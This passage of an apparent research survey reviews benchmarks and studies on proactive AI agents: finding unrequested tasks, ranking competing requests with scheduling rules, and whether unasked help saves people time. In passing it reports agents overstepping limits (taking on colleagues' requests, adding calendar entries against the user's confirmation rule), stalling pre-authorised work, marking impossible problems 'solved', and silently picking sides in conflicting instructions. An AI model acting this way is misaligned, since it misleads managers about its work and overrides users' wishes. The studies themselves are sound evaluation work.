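GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did best, scoring 40% on the final step. This is an average that includes half credit for the right action with most of the critical details, so it is not the share of problems solved. The best score for identifying the problem was 43%. The most common mistake was naming the wrong root cause, which happened in 65% to 85% of failed identifications, depending on the model.

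Three people who tried a much shorter version, without the irrelevant documents, averaged 71% on identification and 67% on choosing the action, so the amount of material seems to cause much of the difficulty. This matters for the wholesale firm, whose records would not fit into a model's context window. Agents that had to find PROBE's documents with search tools scored 11% at best, even though they used GPT-5-mini, which did about as well as GPT-5 when given all the documents at once. Search tools help less when the agent doesn't yet know what it is looking for.

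Every PROBE case contains exactly one problem, so the benchmark doesn't test whether models can recognize when nothing is wrong. They may be bad at this. *ProEvent* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) had models keep a user's timetable up to date from incoming chat messages. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed the timetable in more than 90% of the intervals that required no change, but missed only about 22% of those that did. When it had to reason first about whether a change was necessary, the rate of unneeded changes fell to 41%.

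### Inferring goals from what a user does

An agent can also look for work by watching its user. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user with a half-finished shopping list whose roommate texts that they are out of soap. A proactive assistant would offer to add soap to the list.

The PARE benchmark has 143 scenarios. In each, a language model plays the user and moves through phone apps screen by screen. The assistant sees these actions and any incoming notifications, and it can read the data in every app. At each turn, it either waits or makes a proposal, and it can change data only after the user accepts it.

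Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, each succeeding in 42% of attempts, but neither was reliable. Over four attempts at each scenario, Claude succeeded at least once in 61% of scenarios but all four times in only 18%. Claude made proposals on 13% of turns, and the user accepted 78% of those proposals. GPT-5 made proposals more often, on 28% of turns, and the user accepted 70% of them.

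An agent that makes few proposals doesn't necessarily have good judgment. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, made proposals on only 14% of turns, but the simulated user accepted just 18% of them. In most cases, the user put the proposal aside to look for more information. Gemma had also read less before making a proposal, with about 9 look-ups per scenario compared with 20 for Claude.

PARE covers needs that show up in a user's actions over a few turns. An agent that only watched the accounts manager would not learn about the payment job, because the manager isn't working on it.

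### A simulated company with known answers

*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) went further than either test by requiring agents to find an employee's outstanding tasks and then do them. The Microsoft researchers built a simulated company called AutoBuddy-Bench and a reference agent called AutoBuddy, which can run on different models.

The software generates the company's facts before its messages. It starts from a short description and produces a company profile and a staffing plan. It then gives each employee a dated history of positions, projects and access rights, and generates six months of events, such as business transactions, payroll and experiments. A database of linked records stores all this, so the software can reconstruct the company as it stood on any date. Code works out the correct outcome of each task from the records and the company's rules. After that,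 the software turns the records into emails, chats, calendar entries and files, with a language model writing the documents.

The agent receives one employee's workspace as it stood on one date. The tasks are in ordinary messages, mixed with requests the employee has already answered, requests addressed to colleagues, automated notices and background material. Hidden labels record each item's type, and the workspace does not contain the correct outcomes.

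In the paper's main example, an engineer at an AI lab has to decide which of three training runs to promote. The correct choice is Run A, the best of the runs that can be compared. Run B has the lowest loss, a measure of a model's error, but it used more training data, and the lab compares runs only if they used the same data. The agent must recognize that the request is still open and belongs to this engineer, check what data each run used, and email the answer to the lab's lead. Four of the 120 tasks in the actual test are decisions of this kind.

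The other tasks are more routine. In 49 of them, the agent must change records in customer support, sales, finance or personnel systems according to a stated rule. Another 54 involve writing or updating documents, and the rest concern failed computing jobs or headcount reports.

Chen and colleagues separately score how well an agent finds tasks and how well it completes them. For discovery, the agent lists the tasks it believes the employee owes, and a task counts as found only if the agent cites the message that requested it. Recall is the share of real tasks found. Precision is the number of real tasks found, divided by that number plus the false finds. AutoBuddy then attempts each correctly found task in a fresh session, working from its own earlier notes. The grader compares the workspace before and after, so an agent gets little credit for just reporting that it has finished.

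The end-to-end score is the average execution score over all tasks, with each missed task counted as zero, so it roughly equals recall multiplied by the execution score. For GPT-6.1 Sol, that is 0.989 × 0.548, or about 0.54.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Execution | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.947 | 0.905 | 0.739 | 0.698 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.970 | 0.947 | 0.676 | 0.654 |
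| Grok 4.7 | 0.941 | 0.605 | 0.676 | 0.635 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.989 | 0.904 | 0.548 | 0.541 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.697 | 0.687 | 0.430 | 0.297 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.503 | 0.321 | 0.471 | 0.234 |

### Where the models lose tasks

Across all 17 models, end-to-end scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.70. Weak models never found many of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 60 of the 120 tasks in an average run, which accounted for 65% of the credit it lost. The five models with the highest scores missed three to nine tasks each and lost most of their credit on tasks they had found. They had the most trouble with business systems, where an agent has to change exactly the records that a rule selects.

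GPT-6.1 Sol found nearly every task but stopped to ask, or reported that it could not continue, in 41% of its executions, compared with 7% for Claude Opus 5.5. If it had matched Opus 5.5's execution score, it would have scored about 0.73, the highest in the test. Stopping could only lower its score, because Chen and colleagues had authorized all changes in advance and gave each task a single session, but that does not settle whether it was wrong to stop.

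Some execution failures began during discovery. In one task, a manager wanted to know which computing jobs had failed and complained that nothing had arrived by email. GPT-5.6 Sol found the request but left the email out of its notes. It later identified the right jobs and causes, but scored zero because it sent them by chat. In another case, GPT-6 Luna found two requests from the same person to send invoices, each with its own rule for which invoices to send. It merged the requests into one task, decided that the rules conflicted, asked which one applied and sent no invoices. The scores may therefore somewhat overstate the strongest models' ability to understand requests and understate their ability to carry them out.

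Over three runs of each model, the agents also listed 1,663 tasks that the employee didn't have. In 60% of these cases, the agent reopened a request that someone had already answered, and in 28% it took on a request addressed to a colleague. Most of the others came from background material that contained no request. Even Claude Opus 5, which found 97.5% of the real tasks, took on about 17 requests per run that were addressed to colleagues.

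These mistakes hardly affect the end-to-end score, because AutoBuddy carries out only the listed tasks that match real ones. Grok 4.7 came fourth even though about 40% of the entries counted in its precision were false finds. At the wholesale firm, an agent would carry out the false finds too. A customer might receive a second, different answer to a complaint, or two people might issue the same credit note. A firm choosing a model for unattended work should give precision more weight than this ranking does.

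### A buried request and an unmentioned problem

Every task in AutoBuddy-Bench is one that someone has asked for. The customer's complaint at the wholesale firm is the same kind of task, but no message mentions the unsent invoice, so the agent has to notice that something is missing.

If an agent pieced together a real problem like the missing invoice from background emails, AutoBuddy-Bench would count this as a false find, because no one had asked for it to be fixed. Chen and colleagues also set the agent's search period to match the dates of that day's tasks, which an agent in a real workplace could not know. The benchmark shows that the best models can find nearly all of the requests buried in a simulated workspace, but it provides little evidence of whether they would notice the missing invoice.

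PROBE comes closer, since nobody asked the finance manager to chase the IT team, but his documents do describe the delay. *TIDE* (2026) extends PROBE to workspaces with four to six problems each. It also adds a harder setting, in which models receive the source code of real software projects and must find bugs without seeing users' reports of them. In a single pass, GPT-5 mini scored 48% for identifying the workspace problems and 11% for the bugs. Part of that gap must come from the difficulty of the code, since there are up to 646 functions to examine at once.

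*TIDE* proposes a method that works in rounds. In each round, the model sees what it has already found and looks for something else, using short descriptions of typical problems drawn from solved cases. GPT-5 mini's scores rose to 68% and 17%. Running several copies of the model independently did not help, because they kept finding the same obvious problems. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best bug score, at 22%. All the models tested are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, which would probably do better.

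A model can also complete an assigned task competently but miss the problem that matters most. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) gave models 223 professional tasks without naming the underlying difficulty. One task was to write an improvement plan for an engineer whose behavior had driven colleagues away. According to the file, he was the only person who understood three important systems, and he had sued a former employer. The plan might end up as evidence in court, so he could blame his colleagues if he missed a goal that depended on them. Every leading model wrote an ordinary plan with shared goals and scored zero.

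The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 27.9% of the tasks. The score was low partly because a response failed if it missed any core criterion, even if the model had noticed most of what mattered. Models could explain the relevant ideas when asked directly, so they did not simply lack the knowledge.

Agents may see something important and not use it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026) placed complete solutions in agents' working environments. In a test with everyday apps, agents read in more than 90% of attempts that a certain command would return the full solution, but used it in fewer than 7%. Some may have avoided it because it looked like cheating, rather than from a lack of curiosity. That explanation fits less well with a result from a set of command-line tasks, where giving one model more time to reason raised its use of the solutions from 11% to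 37%.

Newer models are much better at noticing faults in short, self-contained problems. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) made 30 mechanics problems impossible by changing one detail in each, and didn't warn the models. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7 of the 30, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra rejected all of them. Three other recent models failed to reject a total of 12. In 11 of those cases, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected version, and still gave the original problem the status "solved". If the accounts agent did this, a manager who read only the status would not learn that the bank records were inconsistent.

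### A test for the harder case

Testing whether agents notice problems on their own would require workspaces where something is missing or inconsistent and nobody has written about it. At the wholesale firm, this could be a delivery without an invoice. As in Yang and Wang's study, each case should be paired with a matching case that has no problem, such as the same delivery to a customer whose contract specifies monthly billing. The agent would get credit for a pair only if it reported the problem in the first case and left the second alone.

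Suppose one agent reports 90% of the real gaps but raises false alarms in 60% of the sound versions. If the two kinds of error are independent, it gets 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%, of the pairs right. A more careful agent that reports 70% of the real gaps and raises false alarms in 5% of the sound versions gets about 67% right. A test without the sound versions would rank the first agent higher.

The clues must not stand out. Maloo found notes in the test material that revealed the answer, such as a comment that a contract term was "surprisingly loose", and replaced them with the plain facts. Telling an agent to look for a problem also suggests that there probably is one, so the agent should receive only its ordinary mandate. On many days there should be nothing to find.

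Scoring should show where an agent fails. DiscRun-Bench, Chen and Arifuzzaman's benchmark for agents that work with raw data, does this by separating the discovery of a hazard from the work that takes it into account. In one version of the missing-invoice test, evaluators could tell the agent about the gap. An agent that succeeds only in that version can do the work but doesn't notice the problem. Permissions should also vary, so that the right response is sometimes to repair the fault and sometimes to report it to the team responsible.

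Planted problems are limited to those a designer can imagine. To avoid this limit, a firm could give an agent its records up to a past date and check the agent's findings against problems that staff discovered later. The software test in *TIDE* similarly uses bugs that real users reported. People would still have to review the agent's other findings, because some might be real problems that staff never noticed.

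## Can agents rank competing tasks from several people?

An agent that has found several tasks still has to decide which to do first. Researchers in factory scheduling solved much of this problem in the 1950s for a single worker who knows what each task involves. Their rules can be used to judge the order an agent chooses.

### Two scheduling rules

The first rule is to do the task with the earliest due date first. If any order meets every deadline, this one does, as long as all the tasks are available at the start. The rule ignores how much each deadline matters, and it can't rank tasks that have no deadline.

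Smith's rule, which Wayne Smith published in 1956, ranks tasks that cause some loss for every hour they remain unfinished. The worker divides each task's hourly loss by the hours it takes to complete and starts with the task that has the highest result.

Suppose the accounts agent at the wholesale firm starts at eight in the morning with three tasks. Entering the missing payments by hand takes three hours and costs 6 points for each hour until it is done, because mistaken reminders keep going out. Answering the complaint takes one hour and costs 4 points an hour. Correcting the forty contact details takes two hours and costs 1 point an hour. The ratios are 2, 4 and 0.5, so the complaint comes first, then the payments, then the contact details. The agent finishes them after one, four and six hours, for a total delay cost of

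1 × 4 + 4 × 6 + 6 × 1 = 34.

In the order listed, the total is 3 × 6 + 4 × 4 + 6 × 1 = 40. Swapping the payments and the complaint lowers it by 6 points. Doing the payments first delays the complaint by three hours, which adds 12 points, while doing the complaint first delays the payments by one hour, which adds 6. Swapping any two neighboring tasks that are in the wrong order by Smith's ratio also lowers the total.

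However, the colleague in sales wanted the contact details by noon, and Smith's rule takes no account of that.

| Order | Contact details ready | Total delay cost |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint, payments, contact details (Smith's rule) | 14:00 | 34 |
| Payments, complaint, contact details (as listed) | 14:00 | 40 |
| Complaint, contact details, payments | 11:00 | 43 |
| Contact details, complaint, payments (earliest due date first) | 10:00 | 50 |

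The third order has the lowest penalty of those that meet the noon deadline. Its penalty is 9 points higher than that of Smith's order, so it is the better choice only if missing the deadline would do more than 9 points of harm.

The agent doesn't need exact values to order these tasks. The complaint stays ahead of the payments as long as delaying it loses more than 2 points an hour, which is half the estimate. But both rules assume that no task depends on another. If the agent had to find the payment before it could answer the complaint, it would need a different order.

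### Why offices are harder

The agent has to infer the cost of delaying each task from contracts, past correspondence and what it knows about business, because nobody at the wholesale firm states a figure such as 4 points an hour. The cost also falls on different people. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with several users as maximizing a sum in which each person's benefit is multiplied by a priority weight. Someone outside the agent sets the weights in this formula, but a mandate to keep the accounts in order doesn't include any. If the firm gave the sales colleague's needs nine times the weight, the cost of delaying the contact details would rise to 9 points an hour and their ratio to 4.5, which would move them from last place to first.

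Yang and colleagues doubt that ordinary training prepares models to rank competing tasks from several people. Training conversations normally have one user, and training on human preferences usually reduces those preferences to a single reward. Without a rule for settling conflicts, a model may favor whoever words a request most assertively. At the firm, that could be the colleague who sends three reminders about the contact details rather than the customer who wrote once, six days ago.

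Seniority is an unreliable guide too. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, 2026) studied an agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months, and interviewed 17 people who worked with it. One interviewee compared it to an intern taking instructions from nine people on the team. On that interviewee's team, the agent tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. The vice president had the most authority in the group but was not the person who fixes bugs. An agent that ranks requests by job title would make a similar mistake if it put a director's question about the office party ahead of a clerk's warning about an unpaid supplier.

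The review *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) lists ranking competing tasks among the things assistants get wrong when several people give them instructions. An assistant may follow the person with less authority, settle similar conflicts inconsistently, or respect the hierarchy but overlook what the organization wanted.

### Doing one task now and the other later

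Oh and colleagues tested whether agents can rank two tasks for one user, a simpler case than ranking tasks from several people. Their test, Proactivity-Gym, has ten scenarios that each cover seven to ten simulated days of work or private life. They ran nine models in up to three harnesses each, for a total of 23 combinations, with 90 runs per combination. They turned off the models' reasoning modes in the main runs.

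Each scenario has one period in which two tasks compete for the same time, attention or resource. One will miss its deadline if the agent puts it off, and the other can wait. In a shopping scenario, for example, the user has 20 minutes on the phone on Tuesday morning. Reviewing the purchase of a monitor takes 10 minutes and discussing the warranty takes 20. Orders close at noon, but the user can add warranty coverage within 30 days. Nobody tells the agent that the two tasks in a scenario compete, and sometimes it has to find one of them in the user's records.

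Two language models judged whether the agent chose the urgent task for immediate attention ("now") and whether it explicitly put off the other ("later"). A run counted as a success only if the agent did both. Proposing the urgent task or asking for approval to do it was enough for "now". An agent that did the urgent task but never mentioned the other one failed.

Agents struggled most with deferral. On average, they chose the urgent task in 44.3% of runs and explicitly deferred the other in 10.8%. Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw did best, choosing the urgent task in 84% of runs, explicitly deferring the other in 65%, and doing both in 62%. The same model in the Claude Code harness did both in 41% of runs. No other model reached 20% when averaged over its harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness improved from 10% to 17% with reasoning at its highest setting.

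These low scores reflect silence more than wrong priorities, a possibility that Oh and colleagues acknowledge. When Opus 5 in OpenClaw deferred a task, it nearly always picked the right task to do first, since its score for both parts was only about 3 points below its score for deferral. The other combinations follow the same pattern. The figure for "now" is also uncertain, because one judge counted 31% of the choices as correct and the other 57%. Silence is still a fault in an assistant, because a manager can't tell whether the agent has postponed a task or forgotten it. Participants in the paper's human study also often rejected help that competed with their current work.

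Better models also tended to be better at timing. The seven combinations with the highest scores for task skill also had the seven highest scores for timing. Across individual runs, the quality of an agent's work correlated only weakly with good timing (*r* = 0.31). Each run contains just one timing decision, so luck has a large effect on its timing score and weakens the correlation.

### Whose request wins

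Muses-Bench, a test by Yang and colleagues, gives a model requests from several people, along with each person's role and level of authority. In one case, a chief executive wants the company to halt development of a new model, while an engineer wants to continue and post updates on a personal blog. The model must list the instructions it accepts and those it refuses. It must follow the company's overall goal and, where requests conflict, the person with more authority.

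The score, called F1, is twice the number of correctly accepted instructions, divided by the number the model accepted plus the number it should have accepted. A model that accepts all four valid instructions and two invalid ones gets 2 × 4 / (6 + 4), or 80%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were just behind. Newer versions of GPT did not always score higher. GPT-5.1 scored 95%, GPT-5.2 scored 57% and GPT-5.4 scored 74%.

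Besides choosing which instructions to accept, the models had to carry them out, and nearly all did so less accurately when the requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94% with compatible requests to 87% with conflicting ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86% to 62%.

So the best models can apply a stated hierarchy. Muses-Bench doesn't show whether they can work out who has authority over what. Yang and colleagues warn against copying its fixed hierarchy in a real firm. They propose basing authority on ownership, delegation and consent, and letting people contest the agent's decision. At the wholesale firm, the IT team would then decide about the payment job even if someone more senior in sales wanted something else.

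When no one has said whose requests take priority, the way they are delivered can affect which one an agent follows. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models with instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as five different ways to write the same field name. When two conflicting instructions were in one message, the models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and whether its reasoning was on. When they were in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. The instructions came from sources such as a user, a tool and the agent's saved notes, so the test only resembles a dispute between colleagues. But it suggests that an agent could favor one of two requests when it reads them in an inbox summary and the other when it reads them as separate emails. The paper also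 cites earlier work in which a phrase such as "CEO requires" in a user's message influenced models more than the message's official rank did.

When models follow one of two conflicting instructions, their replies seldom mention the conflict. By a keyword count, at most 2.92% of such replies flagged it or hedged. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) found somewhat more disclosure when five small and mid-sized models were given two opposing roles of equal authority, such as buyer and seller. When the models were asked directly whether the roles were compatible, 72% of answers acknowledged a conflict, but only 22% did so when the models were doing a task. 45% of answers favored one side outright, and 35% of apparent compromises still leaned toward one role. For buyer and seller, 48% of all answers favored the buyer and 14% the seller.

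At the wholesale firm, one colleague might ask the agent to be lenient with late payers while another asks it to collect every debt this month. An agent that behaved like this could write a reasonable letter that followed one request, and the other colleague would never learn that it had chosen between them. Both studies end with the model's reply, so they can't show whether an agent would take the conflict to the manager. They also tested models much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026.

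An agent can also fail to act on a request because the request is no longer in its context. *Worse Together* (2026) describes groups of 4, 8 or 16 people whose agents had to agree on a shared food order or a trip booking. When a team placed an order or booking, a person's request had reached the agent that placed it in 94% to 99% of cases, but was in that agent's context at the moment of decision in only 47% to 67%. The final result respected the request in 56% to 68% of cases when it was in context, and in 19% to 36% when it wasn't. A list of open requests in the harness might recover the missing ones, which better judgment about priorities would not do.

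### What workplace tests leave out

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) set an early standard for testing agents at office work. It simulated a small software company with internal websites, a chat program and colleagues played by language models. Its 175 tasks covered fields such as software engineering, finance and personnel, and the best agent completed 30% without help. Agents have since scored higher in other simulated workplaces, including about 70% of the available credit in AutoBuddy-Bench, but the tasks differ too much to compare the scores directly.

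In TheAgentCompany, each task has its own grading script, with partial credit for intermediate steps. According to *WorkWorlds* (2026), each task also creates or resets its own environment, so work on one task takes no time away from another. Such a test can't reveal poor ordering. All four orders in the scheduling table would get full marks on it, because the agent finishes every task in each.

Even tests that give an agent several tasks at once usually combine the results into one score. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent an intern who has two to six tasks, must meet deadlines, and must drop other work for meetings. Gemini 3 Flash completed 50% of its tasks when it had two and 36% when it had six, while GPT-5.1 stayed at about 20%. The main measure weights all tasks equally, so neglecting an important task lowers the score as much as neglecting a trivial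 one.

In *CORPGEN*, Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 46 office tasks in one session. As the load grew from about 12 tasks to 46, one agent's completion rate fell from 16.7% to 8.7%, although the number of tasks it finished rose from about two to four. The researchers name the effort of constantly reordering tasks as one of four causes of the lower rate, but they measured only completion, so they can't separate the effect of reordering from that of the other three.

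*EmailBench* (2026) includes an inbox-sorting task, but the request specifies the order of the steps. The agent must file automated messages first, even those marked as important, regardless of how important it thinks they are.

### An experiment that scores the order

A suitable experiment would give an agent more work than it can finish in one simulated working day. Five people might send ten tasks, each of which the agent can reliably complete when it has nothing else to do. Every action would use simulated time. The agent would have to infer how harmful each delay would be from facts in the records, such as a penalty clause or a customer's order history, because no message would state it.

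Evaluators could then calculate the cheapest and the most expensive order and place the agent's order between them:

score = (highest cost − agent's cost) / (highest cost − lowest cost).

For the three tasks at the wholesale firm, the cost runs from 34 to 56 depending on their order, a range of 22. Doing the tasks in the order listed would score 16/22, or 73%, and doing them by earliest due date would score 27%. When costs rise steadily, as they do here, a random order scores 50% on average, so 50% is a natural baseline.

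The facts won't always settle how much harm a delay would do. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) offers a way around this. It has models decide which of two patient messages is more urgent, then uses those comparisons to order a doctor's inbox. For the office test, experienced staff could compare pairs of tasks in the same way, and evaluators could score only the pairs on which the staff agree.

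Evaluators could test what affects an agent's ranking by changing one thing at a time. They could swap the names of a director and a clerk, add "URGENT" and two reminders to a minor request, or move a message from the top of the inbox to the bottom. An agent that ranks by importance should keep the same ranking when only the tone or position changes. Swapping the names should change the ranking only where the sender's authority bears on the task, so some test cases need a senior person with a trivial request.

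Another version would state the costs and durations explicitly. If the agent ranks tasks well in that version but badly in the original, it is weak at judging importance. If it ranks them badly in both, the harness could have the model estimate each task's cost and duration and use ordinary code to sort the tasks.

Some days should also contain a conflict that the agent has no authority to settle, such as two department heads who each want the last hour of the afternoon. The agent would earn credit for reporting the conflict to both of them, or to their manager, and for continuing with other work until someone answers.

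## Do people gain from help they did not ask for?

An agent that finds the right work and ranks it well can still leave the manager worse off, because reading, correcting and rejecting its output takes time. Few researchers have measured the net gain directly. Most measure something easier, such as how often people accept an offer of help.

### What the common measures leave out

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
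|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | The share of offers a person takes up | Time spent checking and correcting; needs that prompted no offer |
| False alarms | Offers made when the person needed nothing | How disruptive each one was |
| Missed needs | Moments when the person needed help and got none | Needs that nobody noticed |
| Net time saved | Time the task would have taken, minus time spent on the agent's version | Stress, loss of control, and the value of work nobody would have done |
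| Willingness to keep the feature on | The person's own verdict after using it | Benefits and mistakes the person never sees |

A high acceptance rate can hide a loss. Suppose the accounts agent drafts replies to customers, each of which would take the manager 10 minutes to write. Checking a draft takes 4 minutes. If the manager accepts it, corrections take another 5, and if not, the manager writes the reply from scratch. At an acceptance rate of 60%, the average reply takes

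4 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 11 minutes.

The manager accepts most of the drafts and loses a minute on every reply.

This calculation follows *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which Horvitz co-wrote about the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. The paper's break-even acceptance rate is the time spent checking and waiting, divided by the difference between writing time and correction time. Here it is 4 / (10 − 5), or 80%. If corrections took only 2 minutes, the break-even rate would fall to 50%, and the same 60% acceptance rate would save the manager 48 seconds per reply.

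Mozannar and colleagues couldn't estimate all of these times. Their best model of checking time explained only 13% of the variation, so they instead predicted whether programmers would accept a suggestion, using 168,000 suggestions shown to 535 programmers. They calculated that Copilot could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, and that programmers would have rejected 95% of the hidden ones anyway. In a smaller data set, 21 programmers also labeled what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared. Adding these labels raised prediction accuracy from 62% to 84%, so acceptance depends heavily on a state of mind that the software can't observe.

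They also found that using acceptance as a reward when choosing which suggestion to display could favor fragments over complete pieces of code. An accounts agent trained this way might learn to draft polite opening lines, which the manager would nearly always accept, and leave the difficult part of the letter unwritten.

### Offers nobody needed

To score offers automatically, researchers need a judge that can predict when a person would refuse. For ProactiveBench, the benchmark in *Proactive Agent*, three people labeled each suggested task as one they would accept or reject, or marked the situation as needing no help. The researchers then trained a small language model to imitate the majority's labels. It agreed with people in 92% of 120 test cases. GPT-4o, without this training, agreed in 51% and approved every unneeded offer. A language model that has not been trained on people's refusals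 may be a poor judge of whether help is welcome.

The trained judge then scored agents on 233 events recorded from real computer use. GPT-4o rarely missed a need, but the judge rejected 52% of its offers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about the same, at 55%. These 2024 results are mainly of historical interest, but the benchmark's scoring method still matters. Its false-alarm rate is the share of offers that were unwanted, which doesn't measure how often the agent interrupts. An agent that makes one useless offer a week has a rate of 100%, while one that makes a hundred offers a day, half of them useless, has a rate of 50%.

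The false-alarm rate can also fall while the user's burden grows. GPT-4o's rate dropped to 36% when it could propose up to three tasks at once, because the whole set counted as accepted if the judge accepted any one of them. A real user would still have had to read every proposal in the set.

In *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared models' decisions with people's behavior instead of using a judge. They recorded more than 500 hours of computer use, mostly by students, and noted when someone turned to an AI system. A model saw the previous five minutes of activity and had to decide whether the user needed help. Among models without extra training or memory, DeepSeek-V3.2 was the most accurate, at 64%. It identified 81% of the moments when people turned to AI, and 61% of its offers came at such moments.

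Those figures would look worse in an ordinary working day. About half of the test moments were moments of need, which implies that the model also offered help at roughly 52% of the others. If only one moment in ten called for help and the model made errors at the same rates, about 15% of its offers would be well timed:

0.1 × 0.81 / (0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.52) ≈ 0.15.

The true share might be higher, because Tang and colleagues deliberately picked quiet moments that resembled moments of need, and most of a working day is probably easier to classify.

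Training on 741 recorded examples of real behavior raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 57% to 74%, while the same number of artificial examples raised it only to 62%. But the moment when someone opens a chatbot is an imperfect guide to when they would welcome an offer of help. They may prefer to think a question through first. The benchmark also classifies people who never thought of asking, as with the forgotten invoice, as needing no help.

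### Speaking too early in a group chat

People can also say afterward when they would have wanted a piece of information. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, 89 people held 35 typed conversations in small groups, either discussing research or planning a trip or event. They then wrote 384 factual messages that might have helped, such as details about prices. For each message, group members marked the best point in the conversation, the range of acceptable points, or that it should not appear. They rejected the message in only 4% of judgments, so the difficulty was almost entirely timing.

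Fifteen models received the same messages. When they could see the full transcript, 93% of the time they chose a point to speak that at least one participant found acceptable. When they had to decide turn by turn, as an agent in a live chat would, they did so only 50% of the time. They spoke before anyone's acceptable range had begun in 46% of cases, and after every range had ended in just 1%.

Outsiders who did the live task also struggled. They spoke too early 40% of the time and hit someone's preferred point in 24% of cases, compared with 19% for the average model and 33% for the best, Gemini 3.6 Flash. The outsiders and the models had to guess where the conversation was going, while the participants already knew.

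The models' written reasoning suggests why they spoke too early. They argued that the message was relevant to the current turn in 93% of their explanations for speaking, and considered waiting in 0.14%. Each turn also gave a model another chance to speak too early, and it could not take a message back. If the right moment comes after 25 turns and a model has a 3% chance of speaking by mistake at each one, it will speak too early 53% of the time. An always-on agent that reconsiders the same suggestion every half hour has a similar problem, even if it rarely misjudges any single moment.

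A well-placed message might still not help, because the participants made their choices after the conversation ended, and a message sent during it would have changed what followed.

### Experiments with programmers

Programming is convenient for studying the gain itself because an assistant can see the work in progress and researchers can test the result. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had 65 students write code for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one that also made suggestions unasked. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of three proactive versions. All three raised the test pass rate of the students' code, by 12% to 18%.

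The students' opinions varied much more than their results. Of those who used the basic proactive version, 90% preferred it to the ordinary assistant. Of those whose version could also preview its changes in the code, 80% preferred theirs. Only 47% preferred a third version, which waited 5 seconds between suggestions instead of 20 and showed up to five at a time instead of three. Students called it distracting and annoying, although it raised their test results about as much as the preview version did.

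However, the comparison has a serious weakness because the proactive assistant could read the student's code, while the ordinary one had only what the student typed or pasted into the chat. One student complained that the ordinary assistant was useless because it lacked this context. Some or all of the gain may therefore come from access to the code, which an assistant that only responds to requests could also have.

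*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) reports a smaller experiment that kept the underlying model and its instructions the same. Eighteen computer science students each completed three tasks, one with an assistant that answered only when prompted and two with proactive versions. The proactive assistants intervened 398 times. Students engaged with 53% of the interventions, ignored or overlooked 35%, and found 12% disruptive. On a seven-point scale, they rated disruption at 1.6 for the prompted assistant, 4.6 for the basic proactive one, and 3.8 for a proactive version that showed where in the file the AI was working. Completion times did not differ significantly, but with only 18 people the study could easily have missed a modest time saving.

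In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional developers for five days. An assistant built into a JetBrains code editor offered them advice on code quality after an unclear request, after they rejected an AI edit, and after a commit, when a developer saves a finished set of changes. Developers engaged with 52% of the offers that followed a commit but dismissed 62% of those that followed a rejected edit, when they were still in the middle of a task.

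This fits the older experiments on interrupting people at breaks in their work, but a pause in typing isn't necessarily a break. The assistant in *Assistance or Disruption?* took inactivity to mean that students were free, but they were often thinking hard. Chen and colleagues' assistant also offered help during pauses, and most students liked it. This may be because it showed a one-line summary in the chat panel, which students could leave unopened, while the assistant in *Assistance or Disruption?* could also change the code.

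Both Kuo and colleagues and *Assistance or Disruption?* report that people spent less time interpreting proactive help than help they had requested. The professional developers averaged 45 seconds for proactive help and 101 seconds for requested help. This difference doesn't show that proactive help saves time overall. The two kinds of help may have dealt with different problems, and an assistant that starts more exchanges can take up more time in total even if each one is short. People may also spend less time because they read less carefully. Several students worried that they no longer understood their own code, and one felt less ownership of it the more the assistant did unasked.

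### Trust after a correct but unwanted action

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how one unwelcome action affects a person's willingness to accept later help. Oh and colleagues studied this question with 14 written scenarios. The participants, 24 students and 6 working professionals who all regularly used language models, answered as if they were the user in each scenario.

Four of the scenarios were week-long records of an agent at work. In one, the user takes a language class and tells the agent to get confirmation before adding any review session to the calendar. The agent asks first on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a session and a reminder without asking and reports it afterward. The slot is free and the entries are correct. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the second, fourth and seventh days.

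Trust fell by 1.86 points on average when an agent stopped respecting the user's wishes, but rose by only 1.27 when an agent went back to respecting them. When an agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the appropriateness of its last action 4.71 out of 5. One participant explained that nothing guaranteed the agent wouldn't behave badly again.

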